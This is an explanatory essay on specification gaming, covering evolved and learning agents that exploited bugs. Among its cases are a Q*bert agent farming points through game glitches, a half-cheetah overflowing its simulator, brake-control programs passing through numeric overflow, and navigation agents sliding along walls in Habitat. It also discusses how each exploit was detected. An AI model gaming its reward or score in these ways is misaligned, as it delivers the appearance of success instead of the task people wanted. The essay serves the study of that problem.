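In February 2018, three researchers at the University of Freiburg published a score that, unlike the flying robot's fitness curve, looked unusual. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) described a program that had evolved to play the video game Q*bert. The program averaged 263,242 points, about 20 times the best result of the method it was compared with, and came close to a million in some episodes.

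### A simple evolution strategy

OpenAI had shown in 2017 that a fairly elaborate form of artificial evolution could train neural networks to play Atari games. The Freiburg team's paper was about whether a very basic "evolution strategy" from the 1970s would do as well, not about exploits. The team tested it on eight games, using a network that took in the pixels on the screen and chose the joystick movements.

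Such a network has about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, written together as θ. In each generation the algorithm makes 798 copies of the current network, adds random noise ε to each, and has each copy play one episode, which lasts until the game ends or a step limit runs out. It ranks the copies by score and moves the network towards the best 50:

θ(new) = θ(old) + σ × (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

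Here ε₁ is the noise in the copy with the highest score, σ sets the size of the mutations, and the weights w get smaller further down the ranking. A copy's influence depends only on its rank, so winning by a million points counts no more than winning by ten. But a single lucky episode is enough to put a copy at the top.

For each game, the team did three training runs, each taking ten hours on 400 processors. They tested the final network from each run in 30 episodes. Each episode began with a random wait of up to 30 steps, so that the network didn't always start from the same situation.

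### Two ways to stay on the first pyramid

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and when all the cubes have changed, the player gets a bonus and moves to the next level. Enemies come down the pyramid, including Coily, a purple snake that bounces after the player. The Freiburg team ran the Atari 2600 home console version in an emulator.

In the first exploit, the agent collected some points and then stopped working through the level. It waited until Coily was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid. Coily followed and died, which earned points, and the agent repeated this over and over. Chrabaszcz and colleagues thought at first that the agent lost a life with each jump, and that killing Coily earned enough points to gain a new one.

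Longtime players of the game had a better explanation. In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) started on AtariAge, a forum for Atari players, a user called FujiSkunk explained that the player's death doesn't count if the two jumps are timed correctly. The Freiburg team later corrected its explanation to match. The Atari Compendium, a reference site, lists almost the same trick under the name of a player, Tom E. Swingle, except that he jumped off the right side of the pyramid and the agent jumped off the left.

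The second exploit produced the enormous scores. The agent completed the first level and then kept hopping from cube to cube, apparently at random. The second level didn't start, but the cubes blinked and the agent rapidly gained points until the episode reached its step limit.

### An average that no episode resembled

These are the Q*bert results after the full training time, with each method's three runs in order of score. The number after the ± is presumably the standard deviation of the scores across the 30 evaluation episodes.

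| Run | Basic evolution strategy | OpenAI's method, as the Freiburg team rebuilt it |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| Second | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| Third | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 4,300 ± 0 |

A Q*bert score can't go below zero, so a spread much larger than the average means that a few episodes scored far above the rest. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 22 of the 30 episodes had a low score and the bug paid close to a million. Suppose that the 22 scored 4,000 each and the other eight scored 975,000. (Both figures are guesses, but the lower one hardly matters.) Then

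average = (8 × 975,000 + 22 × 4,000) / 30 ≈ 262,900

spread = (975,000 − 4,000) × √(8/30 × 22/30) ≈ 429,400

Both are within about 1 percent of the published figures. So probably no episode scored close to the average, and the typical episode scored poorly.

It also works backwards, which is more useful to someone who has only the table. If a fraction p of episodes score some high value H and the rest score almost nothing, the average is pH and the spread is H√(p(1 − p)). Dividing the spread by the average and solving for p gives

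p = 1 / (1 + (spread/average)²) = 1 / (1 + 1.645²) ≈ 0.27

That is about eight episodes in 30, and H = 263,242 / 0.27, or roughly 975,000. The spread was therefore a sign that the network sometimes behaved completely differently from usual, and it could be used to estimate how often.

A wide spread in scores, like the one in Q*bert, could also occur without an exploit. In the same experiments, one run of Breakout, a game about knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, averaged 105.7 points with a spread of 158. Its best solution was legitimate. The agent made a hole at one side of the wall and sent the ball through it, which scores many points quickly, but from other starting conditions the same network soon lost. Uneven results were common with this method. Fuks, Awad and colleagues complained in *An Evolution Strategy with Progressive Episode Lengths for Playing Games* that its agents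 could score well at Pong and still miss easy balls. A researcher used to such agents might have attributed the Q*bert spread to brittleness and not investigated further.

The baiting trick may not have produced an unusual score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't say which run it came from. If it was one of the other two in the table, that run's average score was below 17,000, which is good but not startling.

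### The score or the video

Chrabaszcz and colleagues present both exploits in their qualitative analysis, as results of "visual inspection and comparison" of the agents. They don't say whether an odd score led them to look at Q*bert or whether they were watching videos of every game anyway. They published a video of all the games, which suggests the second, but a score near a million would have been hard to overlook once anyone printed the scores of individual episodes, so either is possible.

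If they found the bug by watching video, they needed some luck or patience. A copy of the code in liorfuks's repository *meta_pop* comes with instructions to rerun the viewer until the bug appears, since it appeared in only 8 of 30 episodes. At that rate, a viewer has a 27 percent chance of seeing the bug in one episode and needs to watch eight for a better than 90 percent chance. The instructions also link to a video in which the same network fails to trigger the bug and looks like a mediocre Q*bert player.

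The video doesn't show the near-million score either. On the Atari 2600 the score rolls over at 100,000, so the display never goes above 99,999. A run of 975,000 points would roll over nine times and leave 75,000 on the screen. The full total must have come from software that kept adding up the points after the display rolled over.

The right video is very good confirmation, though. Anyone who knows the game can see that the level is over and the next one hasn't begun. Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the original arcade game, said it "certainly doesn't look right", the BBC reported in *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game*, but he knew the clip was supposed to show a bug. The baiting is less clear-cut. A viewer would notice that the agent had given up on the cubes, but people who play for points use the trick too, and might call it good play.

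### What players found out about the bug

Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that they didn't know why the blinking bug occurred. Knight reports in *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q*bert bug* that Davis pointed out on Twitter that he hadn't written the home version, and that he doubted the arcade machine would behave the same way. So hobbyists did most of the work of diagnosing the bug.

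In another AtariAge thread, started by LS650 (2018), players discussed whether the bug was in the game itself. One thought a fault in the researchers' emulator was more likely. Another remembered seeing the blinking once on a real console but didn't know how it had started. FujiSkunk had triggered it several times by tugging the joystick while the end-of-level bonus was still counting, to get moving early. Q*bert would sometimes jump off the bottom of the pyramid, and the next level would come up in the wrong colours. FujiSkunk didn't remember noticing the extra points. The BBC's report that no human player was believed to have found these tricks was therefore wrong about the baiting and half wrong about the blinking, which players had stumbled on but never exploited.

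By the end of March, a player had reproduced the blinking bug on a real console, which showed that the emulator hadn't caused it. According to the Atari Compendium, which credits Glen Sampson and Scott Stilphen along with the researchers, repeating the agent's exact moves brings out a red Coily and the next round begins normally. To trigger the bug, the player also has to pause very briefly after completing the level, before making the first jump.

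The best explanation of what causes the bug dates from July 2020, when a member called ChildOfCv added to LS650's thread after going through the game's code. The game stores the horizontal positions of falling objects in a list, row by row, and the timer that counts down the end-of-level bonus is in the next memory location. ChildOfCv guessed that an older bug, which sometimes makes Coily move two squares at once, had put the snake in a seventh row below the six real ones. The game would then repeatedly overwrite the timer with Coily's position, so the timer would never reach zero and the bonus would never stop. This fits the agent's pattern of play, in which the level ended with Q*bert on the bottom row and Coily just above. But ChildOfCv called it a theory and hadn't tested it against the memory of a running game.

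None of this would be visible in an ordinary video. Coily has left the screen by then, and the timer was never on it.

### The half-cheetah that cartwheeled

A similar case from 2021 is better documented. In the half-cheetah, a standard test for reinforcement learning, a flat simulated animal with one front leg and one back leg earns reward for its forward speed. *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan et al., 2021) used it to test automatic tuning of a learning algorithm's settings, such as how far ahead it plans. In the paper's most successful method, the settings evolve while a population of agents trains in parallel.

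Many of the tuned agents learned to run and scored around 10,000. Others learned to chain cartwheels together, which built up far more speed than running, and scored about 50,000. Some went so fast that the simulator, MuJoCo, stopped with a numerical overflow (a number too large for the computer to represent). Zhang and colleagues labeled these points "Simulation Broken" on their graphs.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so 50,000 points is an average of 50 per step. If the speed is in metres per second, the half-cheetah averaged 180 kilometres per hour, faster than any real cheetah can run.

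The researchers could have noticed this in at least three ways. The score was several times higher than that of the running agents, the cartwheels were obvious on video, and MuJoCo's log contained a warning. In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) paraphrase the warning, which reported a huge or infinite acceleration and an unstable simulation. As with Q*bert, neither account gives the order in which the researchers noticed these signs. The warning was unusual because interpreting it required no judgement about how a cheetah should look. It also came late, because an agent could cartwheel for a long time before anything overflowed.

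One variant of the tuning method never found the cartwheel when it was adjusting the planning settings. Whenever an agent's performance dropped sharply, this variant restored an earlier version of the agent. An agent has to stumble and fall before it can learn to turn the fall into a cartwheel, and this variant kept reverting agents after they fell. Its agents learned to run well but scored about 10,000, which would have looked like failure on a leaderboard.

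Zhang and colleagues treated the high scores mainly as good news, describing the agent as so successful that it broke the simulator. Lambert and colleagues took the result as a sign that existing algorithms had more potential than anyone had realised. Whether a cartwheel counts as gaming depends on whether the task was to run or just to go fast. The overflow is easier to judge, because a speed that grows toward infinity has no use.

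### When a score is too high to believe

A high score can only look wrong in comparison with something else, and the clearest comparison is with a known maximum. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so a score of 30 would immediately indicate a fault. Q*bert has no such limit, so the remaining comparison is with human scores, which didn't make the CoastRunners score look odd.

Human scores are a weak upper limit. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) showed that results on Atari games can depend heavily on the maximum playing time, and proposed human world records as a stricter standard than the usual "expert" scores. The blinking bug gives points roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so doubling the step limit would have given the Freiburg team nearly two million. Even a human record might have come from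 an exploit, because players could already roll over the Q*bert counter by baiting Coily.

Earlier results are easier to find than physical limits. The Freiburg team had a score of 12,775 in the next column, and Zhang and colleagues had a population of ordinary runners. But a big improvement on earlier results can be mistaken for a breakthrough, as Krčah's tenfold jumps might have been. A result that breaks a physical limit is harder to explain away, but the score has to measure something physical, like the speed of a half-cheetah or the forces in Robert Feldt's simulated aircraft brakes, and points in Q*bert don't measure anything outside the game.

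## Aircraft brakes, carbon atoms, lenses and rock layers that scored too well

In the late 1990s Robert Feldt, a doctoral student at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used artificial evolution to write programs that control the brakes of landing aircraft. He expected to wait many generations for a good one. According to Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, evolution produced nearly perfect programs almost immediately, and they seemed able to stop even heavy bombers. A good enough program might have earned such a score, unlike the near-million score in Q*bert, but Feldt was suspicious because he thought the problem was too hard to solve so quickly.

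### What made the brakes difficult

*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes the system, which stops aircraft on a runway. The aircraft hooks a cable, which unwinds tape from two drums, and brakes slow the drums. Every 10 metres, the program reads how much cable has run out and how fast the drums are turning, and sets the brake pressure for the next 10 metres. The aircraft has to stop within 335 metres, as close as possible to a target distance. The braking mustn't put more than 360,000 newtons of force on the cable, slow the pilot at more than 2.8 g (2.8 times the acceleration of gravity) or put more force on the hook than the aircraft's structure can take.

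The aircraft's mass can be anything from 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms, and the program receives no direct information about it. The most energetic aircraft in the specification carries 88.1 million joules. To stop it in 335 metres with a steady pull takes a force of

F = energy / distance = 88,100,000 / 335 ≈ 263,000 newtons

The same pull would slow a 4,000-kilogram aircraft at about 66 metres per second squared, or 6.7 g, which is more than twice the pilot's limit. A good program therefore has to use the way the drums slow down to work out whether the aircraft is heavy or light, before the aircraft has used much of the runway.

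In the published experiment, Feldt scored each program on 25 simulated landings. Breaking a limit added a large penalty to the total, and a perfect program would have scored zero.

### From the algorithm to the simulator

The nearly perfect scores could have meant that the problem was easier than Feldt thought, or that the evolutionary algorithm or the simulator had a bug. Feldt found no bug in the algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs were braking with enormous force. When the aircraft's hook caught the cable, the number for the force was sometimes too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so the program got a perfect score.

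Small whole numbers show how this can happen. (This is an illustration, not Feldt's code.) Suppose a computer stores a force in eight binary digits, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. Anything above the eighth digit is lost, so the computer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 256:

| Actual force | Stored force |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 255 | 255 |
| 256 | 0 |
| 300 | 44 |
| 512 | 0 |

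A program that brakes with a force of 256 now looks gentler than one that brakes with a force of 1. Most excessive forces don't come out at exactly zero, but evolution only has to find some that do.

Feldt himself had earlier given a different account in his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002). He wrote that the programs got a perfect score by outputting "NotANumber" at a crucial step. A computer gives this value when a calculation has no meaningful result. The published experiment used Java and floating-point numbers, the usual format for numbers with fractions. In that format, a number that grows too large becomes infinity instead of rolling over to zero, and infinity minus infinity is NotANumber. Any test of whether NotANumber is greater than a limit comes out false. So if the scoring code tested whether the force was above 360,000 newtons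 and whether the stopping point was beyond 335 metres, both tests would have come out false and the program would have escaped both penalties.

This would also explain an oddity in the rollover version. An aircraft with no force on it doesn't stop, so it should have run off the end of the runway and earned a large penalty. Feldt doesn't describe the scoring code in this much detail, so the explanation is a guess. But he wrote the thesis only about four years after the experiment, while the collection of anecdotes appeared about twenty years after it. The collection also puts the brakes on an aircraft carrier, whereas the 1998 paper has a runway. In both versions, a hard problem seemed easy to solve, and the fault was in the simulator.

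The first sign of a problem was a very good score reached in very little time. Until the bug was found, the programs might simply have been good, so finding it seems to have both confirmed the problem and explained it. A video would have helped little, because a viewer can see whether an aircraft stops but would struggle to tell 2.8 g from 6.7 g without measuring the distance. The force on a hook isn't visible at all.

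Feldt fixed the fault, checked the simulator for others and started again. The new results suggest he had been right about the difficulty. The best of the 80 programs in the 1998 paper failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the average program failed about 1,300. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, looked at 400 programs and found that many let heavy, fast aircraft run too far or slowed light, fast ones too sharply. Some did better with one kind of aircraft at the expense of the other, as the calculation above would suggest. In the 1998 paper Feldt warned that the environment used to score the programs was a "single point of failure" and had to be free from errors, but he did not mention the error that evolution had found.

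### Carbon atoms on a single point

William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, had a similar experience with a group of physicists. They were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, like the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The fitness function was the physicists' own well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. Evolution reached a very low energy by putting all the atoms in the same place.

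Lehman and colleagues don't give the physicists' formula, but a common one for atoms that aren't bonded to each other, the Buckingham potential, has exactly this weakness. It gives the energy of two atoms at a distance r as

E(r) = A e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

where A, B and C are positive constants. The first term pushes the atoms apart and the second pulls them together. The formula works well at the distances where atoms are normally found. But as r shrinks towards zero, the first term never exceeds A while the second grows without limit, so the energy falls towards minus infinity. Sixty atoms form 1,770 pairs, and piling them all up gives every pair this impossible energy. Physicists could use such a formula for years without running into the problem, because they would have no reason to try that arrangement.

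It takes very little physics to spot this failure. A drawing would show one ball where there should be dozens, and anyone who knows that atoms take up space could reject it, though some viewers might blame the drawing software. The published story doesn't include how the physicists noticed. They may not have needed a drawing, since a list of coordinates would have repeated the same three numbers over and over, and the energy may have been lower than any real carbon could have.

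When the physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physics model allowed it. After the physicists patched the model, evolution found another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

### A lens system 23 metres long

At a 1990 conference, lens designers competed to find the best system of four lenses for light of a single colour, which had to focus light into the smallest possible spots. The best entries were thought to be unbeatable. Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007), in *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, beat them. The best human design had a blur spot of 0.00218 millimetres, and theirs had one of 0.00167, about 23 percent smaller. (Lehman and colleagues give the improvement as a factor of two.)

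The evolved system was 23 metres long. According to Lehman and colleagues, it met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick.

A picture wouldn't necessarily have revealed this. Gagné and colleagues put the competing designs on one slide, each drawn at its own scale. The best human design is labelled with a scale of 0.54 and the evolved one with 0.0073, so the drawing software had shrunk the evolved system 74 times as much. Someone who overlooked the labels could not have told that the block of glass taking up most of the evolved system's drawing was longer than a bus.

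Anyone who knows the length can object to it without knowing optics. The team did know it, because a slide in their entry to a contest for computer-made results that rival human work has the words "23 meters long!" beside the score. In the written part of the entry, Gagné and colleagues claimed a significantly better design and left the length out. Two years earlier, *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* (Thibault, Gagné and colleagues, 2005) had compared the human and evolved systems from an optical designer's point of view, also without discussing the length. The team was trying to beat a benchmark, and by its rules they had. In 2018, the same people contributed the story to Lehman and colleagues' collection, where it served as an example of a fitness function that rewarded the wrong thing. There may never have been a moment when anyone discovered a failure, since the team seems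 to have known the facts all along and later judged them with a different purpose in mind.

The 2005 paper also describes a lens whose weakness did take an expert to find. It was for a real imaging system, and this time the specification limited the length to 44 millimetres. The evolved design's spot was about half the size of the one professional designers had achieved in roughly 40 hours. Thibault and colleagues then simulated manufacturing 20 copies of each design with ordinary small errors in thickness, centring and so on. The errors enlarged the professionals' spot by 300 percent on average and the evolved one by 850 percent. The evolved lens would probably have been worse once manufactured, since they estimated that nine out of ten copies would have a spot under 63 micrometres, compared with 32 for the professionals' lens.

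This didn't surprise Thibault and colleagues. Light took a less smooth path through the evolved lens, and an experienced designer can discard such shapes early. Most other people couldn't tell from drawings of the two five-element lenses which had the better shape. The researchers added that a good shape is hard to put into numbers and depends largely on the designer's personal feeling.

### Rock layers that scored better than the truth

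To find oil, geophysicists set off explosions near the surface and record the echoes. Different rocks carry sound at different speeds, so the task is to find the layout of speeds that would produce those echoes. Marc Schoenauer worked on this with the French Petroleum Institute, using evolutionary algorithms that ended up exposing flaws in the fitness function. He co-wrote a paper about it, *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers* (Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues, 1999).

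Schoenauer and Sebag describe the method in *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*. Each candidate was a list of underground points, each with its own speed of sound. Every other location was given the speed of its nearest point, which divided the ground into many-sided blocks. The fitness function, semblance, relied on the fact that the processed images of the echoes line up horizontally when the speeds are right. The obvious alternative was to simulate the explosion for every candidate and compare the result with the recording. The geological experts considered semblance more robust, and it was about ten times faster.

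Evolution found layouts with very high semblance. Lehman and colleagues report that the experimenters were delighted until an expert looked at the layouts. They were chaotic piles of angular rock, and the expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them. Some, for example, had a layer of very slow rock between two layers of very fast rock. The failure was obvious from an ordinary picture, but only to someone who knew what the underground looks like.

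The team could also have found the problem without an expert. The echoes came from a computer model of an invented piece of ground, so the team already knew the true layout. According to Schoenauer and Sebag, some of the absurd layouts had better semblance than the true one. Comparing the scores would have shown that the fitness function was faulty, because the true layout should have scored best. Neither account makes clear whether anyone made this comparison before the expert objected.

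Some of the expert's knowledge is easy to state, such as that sound can't travel slowly through deep rock, but Schoenauer and Sebag found such rules very difficult to build into the search. They instead alternated between five to ten generations using semblance and two to five using the slower simulation of the explosion. The simulation eliminated the absurd layouts. After 200 hours of computing, the best results had an average error of about 12 percent on part of the test model.

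### Results that only looked like exploits

Sudden perfect scores sometimes come from exploits, as when a batch of broken programs abruptly passed all their tests. But other suspicions as reasonable as Feldt's have turned out to be wrong. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms (small programs) to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense whether there was food underneath them and when to turn, but not where the trail ended. Stepping off the trail lowered their fitness, so the best possible organism seemed to be one that took one step past the end and then stopped. One run nevertheless produced a perfect score.

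This looks like stronger evidence of a fault than Feldt had, because the score was higher than the researchers had thought possible. When they analysed the organism, they found that it counted its steps and stopped after a fixed number, exactly at the end of the trail. They had based their supposed maximum on the assumption that an organism could only react to what it sensed. Lehman and colleagues present the step counter as an elegant solution. But it would presumably stop in the wrong place on a longer trail, so whether it is a good solution depends on whether the researchers wanted an organism that could follow this trail or trails in general.

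The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows had also seemed impossible. Antoine Cully's team was collecting different gaits so that a damaged robot could quickly find one that still worked. When the team watched the video, they saw that the robot really was walking, unlike the creatures in Krčah's video, which weren't jumping. The robot had to flip onto its back first, which might still look like cheating, but the team had deliberately made the simulation ignore the first few tenths of a second in order to measure the steady gait and not the starting position.

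Babak Hodjat's team had the surest way to check a set of rules that seemed too small to work. The rules were for a multiplexer, a logic problem in which some signals form an address that selects one of the others. With two address signals and four data signals, each either on or off, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible inputs, and with three address signals and eight data signals there are 2¹¹ = 2,048. A computer can try every input and compare the result with the right answer, which follows from the definition of the problem.

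An independent source of right answers matters more than the number of tests. Feldt ran 10,000 test landings, but in the same simulator he had used to select the programs. A program that had evolved to exploit an error in the simulator could have passed them all. More landings wouldn't have exposed such an error, so Feldt had to examine the simulator itself.

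## The navigation agent whose simulated success did not carry over to a robot

A physical robot doesn't share the simulator's errors, so testing on one provides a check that Feldt's 10,000 simulated landings couldn't. In *Are We Making Real Progress in Simulated Environments?*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) ran nine navigation agents in a simulator and on a robot in a matching room. All but one succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The simulated rates were almost no help in predicting which agents would do well on the robot.

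### Nine agents in a room and its copy

The task was point-goal navigation. An agent starts in an unfamiliar place and is always given the distance and direction to its goal, but it has to use its camera to find a way around obstacles. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. Agents had become very good at this in simulation, and researchers had competed at it that year in Habitat, the simulator that Kadian and colleagues used.

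The team arranged cardboard boxes in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres in three different layouts and loaded a 3D scan of each into Habitat. A LoCoBot, a wheeled robot about 60 centimetres tall, then drove five routes in each layout. It drove each route three times with each of the nine agents, for a total of 405 runs. These took about 40 hours on the robot, with a person watching throughout for safety, and less than a minute in Habitat.

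To compare the results, the team used Pearson's correlation coefficient. Write sᵢ for agent i's success rate in simulation, rᵢ for its success rate on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ for the averages over all nine agents. Then

correlation = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²)

A value of 1 means that plotting the nine agents' robot results against their simulated results gives a rising straight line, so an agent that scores higher in simulation also scores higher on the robot. A value near 0 means the two sets of results have no such relationship. For success, the value was 0.18.

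This correlation doesn't measure how much worse the agents did on the robot. If every agent had succeeded exactly half as often on the robot as in Habitat, the correlation would have been 1. The actual correlation was low partly because almost all the simulated success rates were close to 100 percent, which left little difference between agents to base predictions on. A second measure, which also accounts for route length, had a correlation of 0.603. Even so, 9 of the 36 pairs of agents changed order between the simulator and the robot when ranked by this measure.

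### Sliding along the walls

Kadian and colleagues write that they found the main cause "upon deeper investigation", but don't describe the investigation. When a simulated agent drove into an obstacle, Habitat moved it to the free spot closest to where the step would have ended, so in effect the agent slid along the obstacle. If it hit a long wall at an angle of 30 degrees, a forward step of 25 centimetres would still take it 25 × cos 30° ≈ 22 centimetres along the wall. The LoCoBot has bump sensors that make it stop on contact, so the same command would not have moved it.

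Sliding also made routes look shorter than they were. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, even if the line went through an obstacle. If an agent slides 10 centimetres along one side of a box and 10 centimetres along the next, it travels 20 centimetres, but Habitat records only about 14, the length of the straight line through the corner. An agent that cuts enough corners can have a measured path shorter than the shortest route a robot could drive. Kadian and colleagues call such paths "better than optimal".

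A path shorter than the shortest possible one breaks a physical limit, and ought to be as easy to spot as a half-cheetah running at 180 kilometres per hour. But the standard measure of efficiency, success weighted by path length (SPL), hides it. The score for a single run is

SPL = S × ℓ* / max(ℓ, ℓ*)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the agent's path and ℓ* is the length of the shortest one. If the shortest path is 10 metres, an agent that succeeds after 12 metres scores 0.83, and an agent that takes the shortest path scores 1. An agent with an impossible path of 9 metres also scores 1, because the formula replaces the 9 with a 10. To notice the problem, someone would have had to look at the path lengths themselves.

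### Switching sliding off

The team fixed this by changing Habitat so that an agent stopped when it hit something. They then reran the simulated tests with sliding on and off, and with 11 levels of random error in the agent's movements, to see which settings best predicted the robot's results. The nine agents and the robot results stayed the same. The best setting had no sliding and no movement error. With that setting, the correlation for success rose from 0.18 to 0.844, and the correlation for SPL rose from 0.603 to 0.875. The number of pairs of agents that changed order fell from nine to five.

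These correlations are imprecise because they come from only nine agents. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.55 to 0.75, and the one around 0.844 from about 0.41 to 0.97. The team also chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine agents on which they reported the improvement, so the improvement is probably overstated. But the correlations aren't the only evidence that sliding was a cause, because the team also showed how a slide produces an impossible path.

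It's less clear how far the agents had learned to exploit sliding. Only three of the nine had trained with it. The averages below come from the team's results for each agent:

| Agents | SPL in Habitat with sliding | SPL in Habitat without sliding | SPL on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained with sliding | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Six trained without sliding | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Performance fell more for the agents that had trained with sliding when it was removed, as expected if they relied on it. But it also fell considerably for the other six, which had never had a chance to learn to exploit sliding. Sliding seems to have helped any agent that bumped into things by letting it make progress despite the collision. The agents that had trained with sliding also did slightly better on the robot than the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that such agents "fail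 disastrously in the real world", although the other six had also trained with random errors in their movements, which complicates the comparison. The low correlation therefore came from both an exploit that some agents may have learned and a test that was too lenient for all of them.

### Whether a video would have given it away

An ordinary video of the simulated agent would probably not have aroused suspicion, because it would show nothing as strange as Krčah's falling poles or the robot that flew away in Tsukuba. The agent reaches its goal, sliding along a wall on the way. This is a familiar sight in video games, where designers let characters slide along walls to make them easier to control. According to Kadian and colleagues, three other simulators for training agents had sliding on by default for the same reason.

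A viewer who knew that the LoCoBot stops on contact could have confirmed the problem from a video by noticing that the agent kept moving after it touched a wall. The impossible paths are easier to see from above. Kadian and colleagues explain them with a map of where the agent can and can't go, on which the straight line from one step to the next leaves the permitted area. Unlike an ordinary video, such a map requires someone to compute the permitted area and draw the path on it.

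The robot's failures would have been far easier to see. A robot stuck against a cardboard box doesn't reach its goal, and the person watching it must have seen many of the failed runs. That person may not have been able to explain them, because one group trained and tested the agents in simulation while another ran the robot thousands of miles away. The paper presents the mismatch between the two sets of results before the sliding, so the team probably noticed the mismatch first. It's only a guess whether they noticed it from a low correlation or from somebody reporting that the robot kept getting stuck.

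### Why a failed robot proves little

Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real performance the reality gap, and gaming is only one of its causes. The real camera may produce pictures that are grainier than the simulated ones or have different colours. The robot's wheels can also slip, its motors can wear out, and people can move the furniture.

In *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning*, Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021) met most of these problems when they sent a LoCoBot through a furnished French castle and a modern office. Glass fronts and mirrors caused errors in its sensor readings, it skidded on slippery floors, and it ran into thick carpets. Some furniture had moved since the team scanned the buildings. An agent trained on scans of 72 other places succeeded in all 10 runs in the simulated office but in only 5 of 10 in the real one. In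 the castle, it succeeded in 8 of 11 simulated runs and all 11 real ones.

Failure on a robot is not a reliable sign of gaming, since the same agent failed in the office but not in the castle. With so few runs, some of the difference may be luck. Sadek and colleagues also added various kinds of error to the simulation to see which mattered. Most kinds of camera noise made little difference, but errors in the agent's movements could reduce its performance to the level of the real robot or below.

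Making a simulator more realistic doesn't necessarily close the gap between simulation and reality. Kadian and colleagues added movement errors based on measurements of a real robot, and their predictions got worse. They suspected that their error model was too simple, or that the measurements came from a robot and room too different from their own. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites later work suggesting that agents can navigate better in the real world after training in a less faithful simulator.

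To find out why a robot failed, researchers therefore have to change one suspected cause at a time. Kadian and colleagues could do this with sliding because the simulator had a setting to turn it on or off. A simulator has no such setting for a worn motor or a misleading mirror unless someone has already thought to include one.

### Robots that needed the wrong amount of noise

Researchers who evolve robot controllers had worried about the reality gap long before Habitat. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs that worked well on simulated robots were nearly certain to fail on real ones. Three years later, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how far a careful simulation could prevent such failures in *Noise and The Reality Gap*.

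They used the Khepera, a round robot less than 6 centimetres across, with eight infrared sensors. They measured how its sensors and wheels behaved, including how much the readings varied at random, and built a simulation from the measurements. They then evolved neural networks in the simulation for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. For each task they ran evolution five times with no simulated noise, five times with the amount measured on the robot, and five times with twice that amount. This gave them 30 networks to try on the real Khepera.

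The researchers then scored, out of 10, how closely each robot's behaviour matched its simulation. For obstacle avoidance, the average was 6.2 with no noise, 8 with the measured amount and 6.8 with double that amount. For the lamp task, the averages were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. The researchers acknowledged that the scores were subjective, and the scorers presumably knew which network was which. But the measured amount of noise scored highest in both tasks, and some of the failures could be explained without the scores.

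In one run without noise, evolution produced a network that always turned exactly 90 degrees. This took the simulated robot repeatedly around the arena without hitting anything and earned a high fitness. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it drifted off the route. It then ran into things because the network was in effect blind on one side, which had not mattered in the simulation.

Too much noise in the simulation caused a stranger failure. A network from one of the double-noise runs steered towards the lamp using two light sensors, one on each side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were only just lit, and neither signal was strong enough to drive its wheel. In simulation, the extra noise occasionally pushed both signals up at once, and the robot lurched forward. This rarely happened on the real Khepera, which jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp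 and sometimes backed into the wall behind it. The network's behaviour in simulation scored 7 out of 10 for quality, but its match with reality scored only 2.

Both networks gamed the simulation, since they scored well by depending on something that wasn't true of the robot. Watching the simulation would not have revealed either case, because in simulation the first robot avoided obstacles and the second reached the lamp. Jakobi and colleagues filmed the real robot from above and turned the films into pictures of its path, which they could compare with the simulated path. The paths clearly differ, but the explanations came from working out what the networks did with their signals.

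Simulated noise can also be wrong in ways unrelated to gaming. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that the standard practice of giving each sensor independent noise was a mistake for some types of sensor, because groups of them tended to err together. Controllers that evolved with a more accurate noise model worked better on the real robot.

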